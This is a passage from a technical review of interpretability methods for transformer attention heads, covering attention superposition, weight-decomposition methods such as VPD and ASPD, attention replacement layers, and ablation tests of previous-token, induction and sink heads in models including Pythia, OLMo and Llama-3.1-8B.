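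Researchers have therefore tried units of analysis that can span several heads. Some split a layer's weight matrices into pieces, and others train a new set of simpler heads to imitate the layer.

### Distributed behaviour and attention superposition

A behaviour is distributed if several heads carry it out jointly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses the term "attention superposition" for a narrower case, in which a group of heads in one layer carries out more behaviours than there are heads in the group. For example, two heads could handle three behaviours if one copies dates, the other copies brackets, and both together copy names. Each head would look like a mixture of two behaviours, and neither would contain all of the name-copying behaviour. If the six heads above carry out only one shared behaviour, that behaviour is distributed but not in superposition.

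Other researchers use "attention superposition" for any case where features are spread across heads. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report evidence for it in this broader sense in *Progress on Attention*, an informal 2025 update from Anthropic. They trained multitoken transcoders, which are networks that imitate an attention layer with a large set of features. Each feature switches on at some tokens, and the transcoder moves it to later tokens using a weighted mix of the original heads' attention patterns.

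The researchers trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, then compared them with a version in which each feature could use only one head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also linked seemingly unrelated tokens more often.

Some of that gap would appear anyway, because a feature that can mix several patterns has more freedom to fit the data. The result also doesn't establish superposition in the narrower sense. Many induction features used nearly the same mix of heads, so the number of features isn't a reliable count of attention behaviours.

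Behaviours may also spread over layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained feature dictionaries on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, which contained the model's clearest induction heads. A joint dictionary needed roughly half as many active features as two separate ones to reach the same error. But both layers read from the same residual stream, so some of the reduction may come from describing the same token content once instead of twice.

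### Splitting the weights

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which the interpretability company Goodfire published in May 2026, doesn't treat heads as units at all. It splits each weight matrix into simple pieces and looks for the few that matter at each token:

1. It writes each matrix $W$ as a sum of rank-one pieces plus a remainder, $W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + D$. A piece measures how far the incoming vector points along $v_c$ and writes a matching amount along $u_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns.
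2. A separate network, trained together with the pieces, gives each piece a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token. A value of 0 means that removing the piece there should leave the model's output unchanged. A penalty keeps the number of important pieces low.
3. Ablation tests those values. VPD multiplies each piece by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, so a fully important piece stays whole while an unimportant one can shrink by any amount. The remainder can shrink too:
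$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top + m_D D, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1, \quad 0 \le m_D \le 1.$$
The model's output probabilities should stay close to the original ones.
4. VPD draws some of these multipliers at random and chooses others adversarially, using gradient ascent to search for the combination that does the most damage. Training then adjusts the pieces and their importances to reduce the damage.
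5. An extra penalty falls on pieces that matter at many tokens. Without it, a single piece can end up combining two unrelated functions.

The adversarial step is there because removing all the "unimportant" pieces together can give a misleading result. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both would seem unimportant in a simple test. Removing only one shifts the logit by 5, which the adversarial search would detect.

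In one example from the paper, the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" after "The princess lost". A search for a small set of pieces that could make this prediction found six, which raised the probability to 0.895. With the worst combination of the supposedly unimportant pieces, however, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included adversarial ablation kept 150 pieces, and the probability fell only to 0.443. The six-piece circuit could predict "her", but it left out most of what the model's own computation depended on.

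### Query and key pieces at every offset

A layer stacks its heads' query matrices into one large matrix and their key matrices into another. VPD splits these large matrices into pieces, so a query piece reads one direction of the residual stream and can write to the queries of every head in the layer. A key piece can do the same for the keys.

Write $u_c^h$ for the part of query piece $c$ that belongs to head $h$, and $u_{c'}^h$ for the matching part of key piece $c'$. The interaction strength between them at offset $\Delta$ is

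$$I^h_{c,c'}(\Delta) = \sigma_c\,\sigma_{c'}\,\lVert v_c\rVert\,\lVert v_{c'}\rVert\;\big(u_c^h\big)^{\!\top} R(\Delta)\, u_{c'}^h,$$

where $R(\Delta)$ is the rotation for that offset. The signs $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_{c'}$ are needed because flipping both $u_c$ and $v_c$ leaves a piece unchanged but reverses the sign of the product. The researchers take each sign from data, as the sign of the piece's average activation on tokens where it is important. Everything else comes from the weights.

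The interaction strength, plotted against the offset, is a positional kernel whose two content vectors come from the pieces. This helps with the main difficulty of kernels, which is choosing suitable vectors in layers beyond the first. For a real pair of tokens, one replaces the lengths and signs with the tokens' actual activations. Summing over every combination of query piece and key piece then gives the head's attention score before scaling, apart from the contribution of the remainders.

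One pair of pieces can produce both a sharp head and a diffuse head. Suppose a pair has the two-frequency kernel from the earlier examples, and both pieces are twice as long in head 1 as in head 2. Over eight tokens, head 1 then puts 78% of its attention on the previous token, and head 2 puts 32% there. A threshold of 0.5 would select only head 1, although both heads use the same pieces and prefer the same offset. If no other pieces contribute, removing the query piece makes both heads attend evenly, with 12.5% on each token.

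### Previous-token attention across a layer

Researchers at Goodfire found something similar in a language model they had trained, with four layers, six heads per layer, 67 million parameters and rotary embeddings. Its clearest previous-token head, L1H1 (layer 1, head 1, counting from zero), puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token on average. Several other heads in the same layer also put substantial attention on that token.

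VPD kept only 15 active query pieces and 48 active key pieces in this layer. The largest of each, q:316 and k:329, are causally important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Their interaction is strongest at small offsets and weak or negative further back, both in L1H1 and in other heads. "Recent-token attention" might describe the behaviour better, since the pair doesn't single out offset 1 in every head.

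The researchers then removed the query pieces one at a time and measured average attention over a set of prompts. Removing q:316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece made no distinguishable difference. On individual prompts, they also subtracted only the interaction between q:316 and k:329 from the attention scores. Attention to recent tokens then disappeared in every head where it had been strong or moderate.

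The second test is more specific, because q:316 has another function. Together with a different key piece, k:119, it directs attention to earlier syntactic boundaries. The paper describes four pairs in this layer:

| Pair | Tokens where the key piece is active | Resulting attention | Main heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| q:316, k:329 | nearly all | to recent tokens | all except L1H4, to varying degrees |
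| q:316, k:119 | punctuation, brackets, line breaks, some common words | to earlier syntactic boundaries | most heads, at different distances |
| q:308, k:218 | "it" | from verbs such as "is" back to "it" | L1H3, with some in L1H5 |
| q:308, k:485 | "there", and also "here" and "it" | from verbs such as "is" back to these words | L1H3, with some in L1H5 |

The boundary pair shows how much a profile of a single head can leave out. L1H2 attends only to very recent boundaries, L1H0 and L1H5 look a few tokens back, and L1H4 looks much further. The same two pieces drive these heads at different ranges, though the heads might seem to have different functions if scored separately. L1H1 also takes part in the first two behaviours, which may help explain why only about 60% of its attention goes to the previous token.

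The layer therefore has distributed behaviours, and some of its heads contribute to more than one. This isn't enough to show superposition in the narrow sense, because the paper examines only a few behaviours in a layer with six heads and doesn't count how many the layer has.

q:316 and k:329 are constantly active, which fits the nearly constant queries or keys that Cheng and colleagues found in larger rotary models. VPD also reports that several heads can share this constant signal.

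However, a shared piece is only limited evidence that heads cooperate. If two heads read the same direction on the same tokens, one piece for both incurs a smaller penalty than two separate pieces. VPD would therefore tend to use a single piece even if each head used its attention for a different purpose. The size of a piece's weights in each head is even weaker evidence, because a piece spans every head by default.

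### What the heads copy

To find out whether the five heads that take part in the recent-token behaviour copy the same information, the researchers compared the heads' OV circuits. They measured how much the heads overlap in the residual stream directions they read from and write to, giving more weight to directions along which the model's activations vary on tokens where k:329 is important. They compared these overlaps with those of random matrices.

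The heads' read and write directions overlapped about as much as random directions would, with the read directions perhaps slightly less and the write directions perhaps slightly more. L1H1 and L1H2 had more similar OV matrices than expected by chance, but seemed to write in quite different directions.

This weakly suggests that the heads divide the previous token's information among them instead of each copying it. They may do this because one head in this model can carry at most 128 dimensions of the 768-dimensional residual stream, while five heads could carry up to 640, which would leave more room for the previous token's identity.

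This evidence is limited, because the differences from random overlap were small and low overlap doesn't show what each head copies. The researchers also didn't test whether later layers need what any particular head wrote. If the heads carry different information, "the model's previous-token head" would be a misleading description, because an induction head might depend on several of them.

One of the paper's examples has a two-step structure similar to that of an induction circuit, though the paper doesn't trace an induction circuit itself. After `<u,v`, the model gives the closing bracket `>` a probability of 0.547. In layer 1, q:316 helps bring information about the opening bracket forward to `v`, partly through k:329 and partly through k:119. Some of this information helps trigger a query piece in layer 2 specific to closing delimiters. That piece then matches key pieces on the opening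 bracket. Removing the relevant output pieces of layer 1 at `v` lowers the probability of `>` to 0.015.

In this circuit, the earlier layer's output affects the later layer's queries, whereas in standard induction it affects the keys. The example still shows that VPD can follow information through two attention layers of a rotary model without assigning each step to a single head. The researchers note that an induction circuit would be harder for their method of grouping pieces, because the method looks only for pieces that are active at the same position, and the circuit's query and key pieces may never be.

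### How faithful the pieces are

VPD reproduces the model's behaviour approximately. The original model has a prediction loss of 2.71, and the sum of all the pieces, without the remainders, has a loss of 2.72. Keeping only the pieces with some causal importance at each token, about 205 of nearly 10,000 active ones, raises the loss to 2.94. The original model reached that loss after about 12% of its training. A circuit built from these pieces could therefore omit details that matter for harder predictions.

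The decomposition also fails when a longer adversarial search chooses which unimportant pieces to remove. The table shows how far the output probabilities then move from the original. For comparison, setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67.

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
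| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

So the model can't do without some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces. The researchers argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because an adversary can exploit tiny amounts of interference from circuits that are otherwise inactive, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. This matters less than it might for the previous-token result, since the tests removed particular pieces and measured attention directly.

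### Using activations to guide the pieces

VPD takes a lot of compute, partly because it measures each piece's effect on the model's final output. Each training step runs the whole model with different ablations, including several runs to find the adversarial ablation. The network that predicts causal importance can also be large. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied VPD to all of GPT-2 small using a network with eight transformer blocks of width 2,048. Those blocks alone contain about 400 million parameters, more than three times as many as GPT-2 small.

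Their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), needs no ablations during training. It learns sparse features of the residual stream and gives each feature one rank-one piece of the weight matrix. The piece is on when its feature is active and off otherwise. If $x$ is the matrix's input and $a_c(r)$ is the activation of feature $c$ in the residual stream $r$, the reconstructed output is

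$$\hat y = \sum_c \mathbf{1}[a_c(r) > 0]\; u_c v_c^\top x.$$

Training brings $\hat y$ close to the matrix's real output and also requires the features to reconstruct $r$. On average, 32 pieces are active at each token. The learning signal is local, so it doesn't have to pass back through the rest of the model. The disadvantage is that the pieces only have to imitate what the matrix does on the training data, and don't have to add up to the original matrix or survive partial ablation.

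Cao and colleagues compared the two methods on one matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model four text excerpts in which a piece was active and one in which a different piece was active, then asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | Matrix | ASPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | MLP input | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | MLP output | 62% | 20% |
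| Qwen-3-8B | attention output | 57% | 22% |

VPD's pieces could therefore be recognised no better than chance in Gemma and barely better in Qwen. Cao and colleagues trained the VPD versions themselves, on single matrices, whereas the Goodfire researchers decomposed their whole model at once. Better settings might improve VPD's results, but the comparison gives reason to doubt that the previous-token analysis would transfer easily to a model with billions of parameters.

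It also doesn't show that ASPD could do that analysis. The three matrices don't produce queries or keys, so rotation didn't affect them. Cao and colleagues' formula for the interaction between query and key pieces leaves out rotation, which is correct for GPT-2 but would give only the offset-0 interaction in Qwen. Adding $R(\Delta)$ to the formula would be simple, but whether the resulting pieces would be informative is untested.

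### Pieces of an induction circuit in GPT-2

Cao and colleagues decomposed each of the 72 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small into 6,144 pieces. They then examined a sentence from the indirect object identification task, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

Head 4.11, GPT-2's main previous-token head, attends from "went" to the first "John". The four strongest query-key pairs combined two query pieces with two key pieces, all active at every token of the sentence except the first. Pairs that matched "follows a name" with "is a name" were also among the strongest, and removing them changed the attention from "went" to "John" the most. A previous-token head can therefore combine general pieces with pieces for particular kinds of content.

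Head 5.5, an induction head, attends from the second "John" to "went", the token that followed the first "John". Its strongest pair matched a query piece for names with a key piece for tokens that follow a name, and removing the pair suppressed the induction pattern. Head 4.11's output piece for "follows a name" contributed strongly to a piece in head 5.5's values. Induction also requires a link into head 5.5's keys, but the evidence for that link is only indirect. The corresponding key piece is active on the same tokens because ASPD uses the same features for queries, keys and values.

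The pieces are also too broad to explain the match. The word "and" also follows a name, "Mary", so a match between names and tokens that follow a name can't explain why the head chooses "went". Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they found no piece for "token after John" and suggest that more pieces per matrix might help.

Cao and colleagues also start their analysis from heads that earlier researchers had identified. ASPD's pieces can span several heads, as VPD's can, but the analysis mostly covers the part of each piece that belongs to a known head. The results show that ASPD can describe the two-head circuit in more detail, but not whether it can find a behaviour that no single head performs clearly.

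### Replacing the attention layer

Before the transcoders, Jermyn and colleagues tried to replace an attention layer with one that has many more heads. This attention replacement layer learns to produce the same output as the original from the same input. A penalty keeps the new heads simple, so that each one should ideally perform a single behaviour, even if the original layer spread that behaviour over several heads.

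The difficulty is to define "simple" so that unrelated behaviours separate but induction stays whole. The penalty that the researchers found best in theory is

$$\big(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_*\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1,$$

for each head, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values.

An idealised example shows why $\beta$ must lie in this range. Suppose a head handles four independent skip-trigrams, rules in which one earlier token and the current token together predict the next. If every singular value is 1, both norms are 4. With $\beta = 0.75$ the penalty is $16^{0.75} = 8$. Four separate heads would have a penalty of 1 each, or 4 in total, so splitting the head lowers the penalty.

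If an induction head matches tokens along four directions and copies along four others, in any combination, its penalty is also 8. Splitting it into rank-one heads would take 16 heads, one per combination, with a total penalty of 16, so keeping it whole gives a lower penalty. The first advantage disappears at $\beta = 0.5$ and the second at $\beta = 1$.

The replacement layers contained heads for particular skip-trigrams and others that appeared to perform induction, but the results stayed messy. The researchers think this was most likely because they hadn't optimised the training well. Scaling to many heads was difficult, there were many loss functions and settings to choose from, and they had no clear measure of which version was better. They still think the approach could probably work, though not easily.

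Even a successful replacement layer might use a different mechanism from the original, because it learns to match the original layer's output, and different attention patterns can sometimes produce the same output. A clean induction head in the replacement therefore wouldn't show that the original layer contains a blurred version of it. This objection applies less to VPD's pieces, because together with the remainder they add up to the original weights.

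Multitoken transcoders reuse the original attention patterns, which avoids most of the training difficulties but means they can't explain how those patterns arise. QK attribution explains the patterns of single heads but doesn't find units that span several heads. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started work on QK diagonalisation, which learns matched pairs of query and key features and tries to rebuild the attention patterns from them. Some versions try to do this for all the heads in a layer at once.

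In almost every variation, roughly a thousand features accounted for nearly all of the induction behaviour, however many features were available. Some were easy to interpret, including one that matched surnames. But the rank-one version couldn't reproduce attention patterns accurately with a reasonable number of active features, and the researchers suspect that such simple features can't capture how those patterns form.

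Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), from Zhengfu He and colleagues, also breaks attention into simpler parts that are active only occasionally. Cao and colleagues group it with methods that describe features and their interactions but don't identify the weights responsible for them.

| Method | Largest model | Part of the model covered | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | Qwen-3-8B | one matrix (all attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small and in Goodfire's 67-million-parameter model) | repeated ablation runs of the whole model, plus a separate importance network |
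| ASPD | Qwen-3-8B | one matrix (all 72 in GPT-2 small) | 2 billion training tokens, with four GPUs for GPT-2 small |
| Multitoken transcoders | 18 layers, size not stated | one layer at a time | 100,000 features, trained on whole contexts |
| Attention replacement layers | not stated | one layer at a time | not stated |

Goodfire's study is the only one in the table that combined query and key pieces with the rotation, and its model had just 67 million parameters.

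### Training the model towards sparse attention

One could also change the model to make its circuits easier to read. Sparse-attention post-training trains an existing model further, with a penalty that pushes it to attend to fewer tokens, while trying to preserve its prediction loss. Training the whole model again takes a lot of compute if the model is large. Afterwards, the ordinary attention scores should work better, because they were designed for heads with sharp patterns.

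A circuit found this way belongs to the retrained model. The original may not have the same circuit even if its prediction loss is equal, because two models can make equally good predictions in different ways. Cao and colleagues draw a related distinction between building models with interpretable weights and recovering structure from weights that already exist.

Further training could sharpen a circuit or rearrange it. If it only scaled up each head's scores, as in the two-frequency example, every head would still prefer the same tokens, and the sparse model would show the original circuit more clearly. But if six heads each put 20% of their attention on the previous token, training could also raise two of them to 60% and leave the other four idle. The total signal would be the same, but the resulting two-head explanation of the behaviour would be false of the original model.

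The six heads might also have copied different information, as the OV analysis weakly suggests for the Goodfire model. A penalty on diffuse attention could then remove some of that information or force the model to send it by another route. If the information mattered for only a few predictions, average loss might change too little to reveal this.

Comparing the two models head by head would help distinguish these cases. If training only sharpened the circuit, each head should keep its preferred offset, and removing the corresponding heads from the original model should damage the same predictions. Checkpoints saved during the extra training would show whether attention sharpened within the same heads or moved between heads. If the behaviour is distributed, the heads would need to be removed from the original model together, because the others may still carry the signal when only one is removed.

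## How do you show that a detected head does the work?

A head's detection score doesn't show whether the head affects the output. A head can attend to the previous token on every prompt and have no effect on it, and several heads with low scores can each contribute to a behaviour. Ablation is the usual test, but it can understate a head's effect if other heads compensate for its removal.

### Heads that cover for one another

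In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model on children's stories and a recall task, in which the model must repeat a codeword that appeared earlier in the text. In one training run, four heads in the first layer each put between 14% and 27% of their attention on the codeword, so all four would fail a threshold of 0.3.

| Heads removed | Accuracy on the recall task |
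|---|---|
| none | 84% |
| L0H3 | 83% |
| L0H6 | 81% |
| L0H14 | 77% |
| L0H15 | 60% |
| all four | 15% |
| four other heads from the same layer | 85% |

Removing the four heads separately caused drops that add up to 37 percentage points, but removing all four at once caused a drop of 69. A researcher who tested heads one at a time would probably have found L0H15 and dismissed L0H3. This model uses absolute positions, but heads can overlap in the same way in a rotary model.

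Xu also trained the model with five other random seeds. The resulting models solved the same task with different heads, mostly in the last three layers, so a list of heads from one model may not apply to another with the same architecture.

### Ranking and screening the heads

Xu's method is to rank the heads by a spectral signal, screen them for a particular attention pattern, and then ablate the ones that pass.

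The spectral signal measures how much a head's output varies between prompts. Xu records the output at the last token of each prompt, stacks these vectors into a matrix and computes its singular values $\sigma_i$. The participation ratio is

$$\text{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

This measure is 1 if the head's output always lies along the same direction, and 20 if the output varies equally along 20 directions. Xu sums it over many training checkpoints, so heads with consistently varied output rank highest.

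This signal doesn't require a target token, so it should help find heads that the usual scores miss. But diffuse attention can raise it too. At the start of training, heads in Pythia's first layer have a ratio of about 60 because they spread their attention over many tokens at random. In models with about a billion parameters, most of the top-ranked heads were general-purpose heads from the first two layers. In Pythia-410m, only three of the 11 heads that passed the induction screen ranked in the top 30.

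The screen uses a selectivity ratio, which compares a head's attention to the target with a baseline for other tokens. The paper defines the baseline as $1/(T-k)$, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $k$ the number of targets. With 256 tokens and one target, the ratio couldn't exceed 255, yet Xu reports values near 100 million. The reported values make sense if the baseline is the head's own average attention to the other tokens, as in the codeword experiment. For a head that puts a share $a$ of its attention on one target, the ratio is then

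$$\text{sel} = \frac{a}{(1-a)/(T-1)} = (T-1)\,\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

On that reading, Xu's thresholds correspond to the following shares of attention.

| Threshold | Purpose | Share needed with 256 tokens | Share needed with 8 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | giving a head a label | 11% | 81% |
| 50 | selecting induction heads | 16% | 88% |
| 100 | selecting previous-token heads | 28% | 93% |

With long prompts, the screen lets through fairly diffuse heads that a fixed threshold of 0.3 would reject, but it is much stricter with short ones. For example, at scale 4 the two-frequency head from the earlier eight-token example puts 78% of its attention on the previous token, yet its selectivity is only about 25. A threshold chosen at one prompt length therefore shouldn't be reused at another.

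The ratio also exaggerates differences between sharp heads. With 256 tokens, a head with 95% of its attention on the target scores about 4,800. To score 98 million, a head must put all but about three millionths of its attention on the target. Both heads are excellent previous-token heads, although their scores differ by a factor of about 20,000.

### Removing the heads from Pythia 1B

Pythia 1B has 128 heads. Xu identified L4H4 as an induction head, L3H5 as a previous-token head (selectivity 98 million) and L4H1 as an attention sink. To test the induction and previous-token heads, Xu used 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. In each, a random pair A B appears once among filler tokens and A returns at the end, so the model should predict B. Xu then set the outputs of selected heads to zero.

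| Heads removed | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 4.05% |
| induction selectivity of at least 50 (L4H4, L7H0 and L7H1) | 3 | 0.25% |
| induction selectivity of at least 30 | 6 | 0.05% |
| induction selectivity of at least 10 | 11 | 0% |
| previous-token selectivity of at least 100 | 8 | 0% |
| random heads from the layers of the three induction heads | 3 | 4.40% |

Removing the three induction heads reduced the number of correct answers from 81 to 5, so they clearly matter on this test. But the model was almost always wrong even before they were removed. Like Venkatesh's test, this one repeats only a single token before the prediction, which gives the model little information to use. A longer repeated sequence would make partial damage easier to measure.

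Another weakness is that the previous-token ablations may not have had their own random controls. Xu lists the same control accuracy, 4.40%, for the previous-token and induction ablations, although the previous-token group is larger and includes heads from other layers. The two other models of this size also have matching control accuracies for the two ablations.

A single random control can also be very unrepresentative. When Xu removed 11 random heads from the relevant layers of Pythia 1B, accuracy rose from 4% to 36%. Eight more random draws gave between 0.65% and 28%, with a mean of 8%. Xu couldn't find the cause. Removing 11 selective heads reduced accuracy to zero, but this is less striking given that one random set reduced it to 0.65%.

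The other two models were OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through eight of 64 MLPs. Removing three induction heads from OLMo reduced accuracy from 1% to 0.05%. Removing four from OLMoE reduced it from 4.8% to zero, but removing random heads also reduced it, to 1.3%. The evidence for OLMoE is better on ordinary text, where removing the induction heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random ones.

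### Selective heads that did not matter

A follow-up, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), tested the same three models on four tasks: indirect object identification, choosing an end year later than a start year, continuing an ordered list such as the days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city. For each task, Xu chose heads that attended to the token that seemed most relevant, then replaced each head's output with its average over the prompts.

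Removing the selected heads often did not reduce accuracy. The table shows five such cases, with changes in percentage points. Controls with a range give the mean and standard deviation over ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Task | Model | What the five selected heads attend to | Change in accuracy | Change with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Pythia 1B | the correct name | +7 | +2.7 ± 4.0 |
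| Indirect object | OLMoE | the repeated name | +1 | −10.6 ± 13.5 |
| Later year | OLMo 1B | the start year | −1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Ordered list | OLMoE | the current item | −2 | −21.3 ± 31.7 |
| City recall | Pythia 1B | the correct city | +37 | −8 (one set) |

Heads with the same attention pattern could matter in one model and not in another. Removing the heads that attend to the start year lowered Pythia's accuracy by 69 points, and removing those that attend to the correct name lowered OLMoE's by 18. On the indirect object task, removing previous-token heads lowered Pythia's accuracy by 82 points but raised OLMo's by 6 and OLMoE's by 26. Removing the standard induction heads changed accuracy on that task by no more than 3 points in any model. A head can therefore be essential for repeating random tokens and nearly irrelevant to another task that also involves copying.

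Some of the heads in the table still affected the output. In OLMoE, removing the heads that attend to the repeated name cut the correct name's lead over the repeated one from 3.95 logits to 0.95. The correct name was still ahead, so accuracy didn't reflect the drop. OLMo's lead on the year task also shrank by about 2 logits.

The Pythia result for the correct name may reflect redundancy. Xu describes the heads that attend to that name as only correlated with the task, because removing them doesn't hurt performance. But removing them together with the heads that attend to the repeated name caused a 53-point drop, compared with 33 points for removing the repeated-name heads alone. If the correct-name heads did nothing, removing them too shouldn't have made the drop so much larger. Xu gives no random control for the combined removal, so this explanation is tentative.

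### How sink heads passed the screen

In the city task, Pythia reads a prompt such as "Mary lives in Paris. John lives in Rome. Mary lives in" and should continue with "Paris". Xu selected five heads, four of which the general screen had labelled as sinks. These four passed the task screen because they also attended to the correct city. Removing all five heads raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, and removing any one raised it by 13 to 23 points.

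Xu suggests that the heads' sink behaviour had been interfering with the task. Their attention on the prompts themselves suggests a simpler explanation, that they blurred the choice between the two cities by copying both with nearly equal strength. The five heads put 30–40% of their attention on the correct city and 20–34% on the wrong one, at least half in total. The value vector at a sink is also usually small, so what the heads copied from the start token is less likely to have done the harm.

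The sink label is weak evidence that a head is useless. A head gets the label if it puts at least about 11% of its attention on the first of 256 tokens and no other pattern scores higher. 54% of Pythia 1B's heads and 78% of OLMo's have this label. Excluding them worked in Pythia, where removing the next five candidates reduced accuracy by 16 points. In OLMo, it would have discarded useful heads. All five candidates for the city task were labelled as sinks, and removing three of them individually reduced accuracy by between 6 and 17 points. Xu had already found a head in Pythia-410m with a selectivity of 287 for the first token and 124 for induction. Removing that head alone halved the model's induction accuracy.

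For these reasons, Xu recommends testing every selected head separately. This reveals heads that work against the task, but it would have missed most of the codeword circuit, so one needs to remove the heads individually and as a group.

### Closure tests

A third paper, *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026), looks for groups of heads that become focused on the same prompts, without using a target token. Xu records each head's largest attention weight on each of 2,000 prompts and marks whether it is above or below that head's median. A statistical model then estimates which heads tend to be above their medians together, and a clustering algorithm divides the heads into groups. Even a head that is always diffuse can join a group, because the method compares each head only with itself. The search still depends partly on the usual labels, since Xu uses them to choose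 the number of clusters and the group to test.

The closure test then sets the group's outputs to zero and compares the effects with those of zeroing five random groups of the same size. A group passes if the loss rises, accuracy falls, the correct token's logit falls, and at least one of these changes is well outside the range for the random groups.

| Model and text | Heads in group | Change in loss | Change with random groups | Verdict |
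|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | pass |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | weak pass |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | pass |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | pass |
| OLMoE, natural | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | fail |

The OLMoE group shows that heads can become focused together without jointly doing useful work. The clustering that produced the group matched the usual head labels much better than clustering on random subsets of the prompts did, but removing the group improved the model's predictions.

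The most impressive result in the table, OLMo's on natural text, is weaker than it appears. The group is 36 standard deviations from the random groups, but all ten of its heads are in the first two layers, while the random heads could come from any layer. Removing heads from early layers often does damage whichever heads are chosen. In Xu's test with ordered lists, removing five random heads from OLMo's first layer lowered the score by an average of 58 points. On synthetic text, where the random heads came from the same layer as the group, the difference was only 1.8 standard deviations.

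Xu recommends the correct token's logit as the main measure, but the token's log-probability would be safer. In Pythia on natural text, the logit fell by 3.0 while the loss barely changed. Xu takes this as a sign that later layers partly repaired the damage. But the loss depends on the correct token's logit relative to the others, so the competing logits must have fallen by nearly as much overall. Accuracy did fall, from 28% to 21%, so the group does seem to matter.

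Xu also ran the test at earlier training checkpoints. At step 512, the heads that would become Pythia 1B's previous-token heads already had a selectivity of 74, but removing them didn't hurt the model. One possible reason is that a head acquires its pattern before later heads learn to use it. In Li's results for smaller Pythia models, the link from the previous-token head to the induction heads was only beginning to strengthen at about this stage.

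### Ranked heads in Llama-3.1-8B

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a 2026 conference blog post, tests the usual scores in a larger model that rotates every dimension. The researchers scored all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on a sequence of 32 random tokens repeated once. They then tested the model on a different task, in which 16 words occupy a four-by-four grid and a random walk moves from each word to a neighbour. The model receives up to 1,400 words of the walk but never the grid. Its accuracy is the total probability it assigns to valid next words.

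An induction circuit can do this without any information about the grid, because any word that has followed "apple" before must be a neighbour of "apple".

| Heads set to zero | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 0.90 |
| top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |

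This is good evidence that ordinary attention scores can help find important heads in a fully rotated model, because the scores came from random tokens and the highest-scoring heads also mattered on a task with real words. It is weaker evidence that the scores can identify the whole circuit. Even after losing its top 32 heads of either kind, the model beat the accuracy of about 0.20 expected from guessing evenly among the 16 words. Heads further down the lists may contribute, or the model may have another way to do part of the task.

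Ablating the top induction heads lowered accuracy but still let it improve as the walk provided more context, whereas ablating the top previous-token heads stopped the improvement. This fits a circuit in which many induction heads depend on a few previous-token heads. However, the random heads weren't matched by layer, so some of the damage could come from which layers the ranked heads are in.

### Zeroing, averaging and patching

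The studies above used different kinds of ablation, which can give very different results for a diffuse head. Suppose the vector that a head copies from token $j$ is the sum of a part $c$ that all tokens share and a part $u_j$ specific to that token. Because attention weights add up to 1, the head's output is

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(c + u_j) = c + \sum_j A_{ij}\,u_j.$$

**Zero ablation** removes both terms. **Mean ablation** replaces the head's output with its average over many prompts, which keeps $c$ and removes most of the token-specific part. **Patching** replaces the output with the head's output on a different prompt, so it changes only what differs between the two prompts.

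For example, suppose $c$ is 3 along some direction, the previous token adds 1 or −1 depending on its identity, and the contributions of all other tokens cancel out. The table shows how much each intervention changes the output when the previous token adds 1 and the patch comes from a prompt where it adds −1.

| Intervention | Sharp head (90% on the previous token) | Diffuse head (20% on the previous token) |
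|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Mean ablation | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Patching | 1.8 | 0.4 |

Zero ablation changes the two heads' outputs by similar amounts, although the sharp head carries 4.5 times as much information about the previous token. If later layers rely on the constant part of a diffuse head's output, removing the head could do a lot of damage even if its token-specific signal is useless. Xu acknowledges that zeroing is unusually destructive and that another ablation method could reverse the difference between OLMoE and the other models.

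Mean ablation avoids this problem but can miss useful contributions that are the same on every prompt. In the city task, the word before each city is always "in". If researchers average a previous-token head's output separately at each position, replacing the output at the cities with that average changes almost nothing, however much the model relies on the head. This error is especially likely with a diffuse head, because its average over a whole prompt hardly varies between prompts with the same template. Using varied prompts makes the error less likely.

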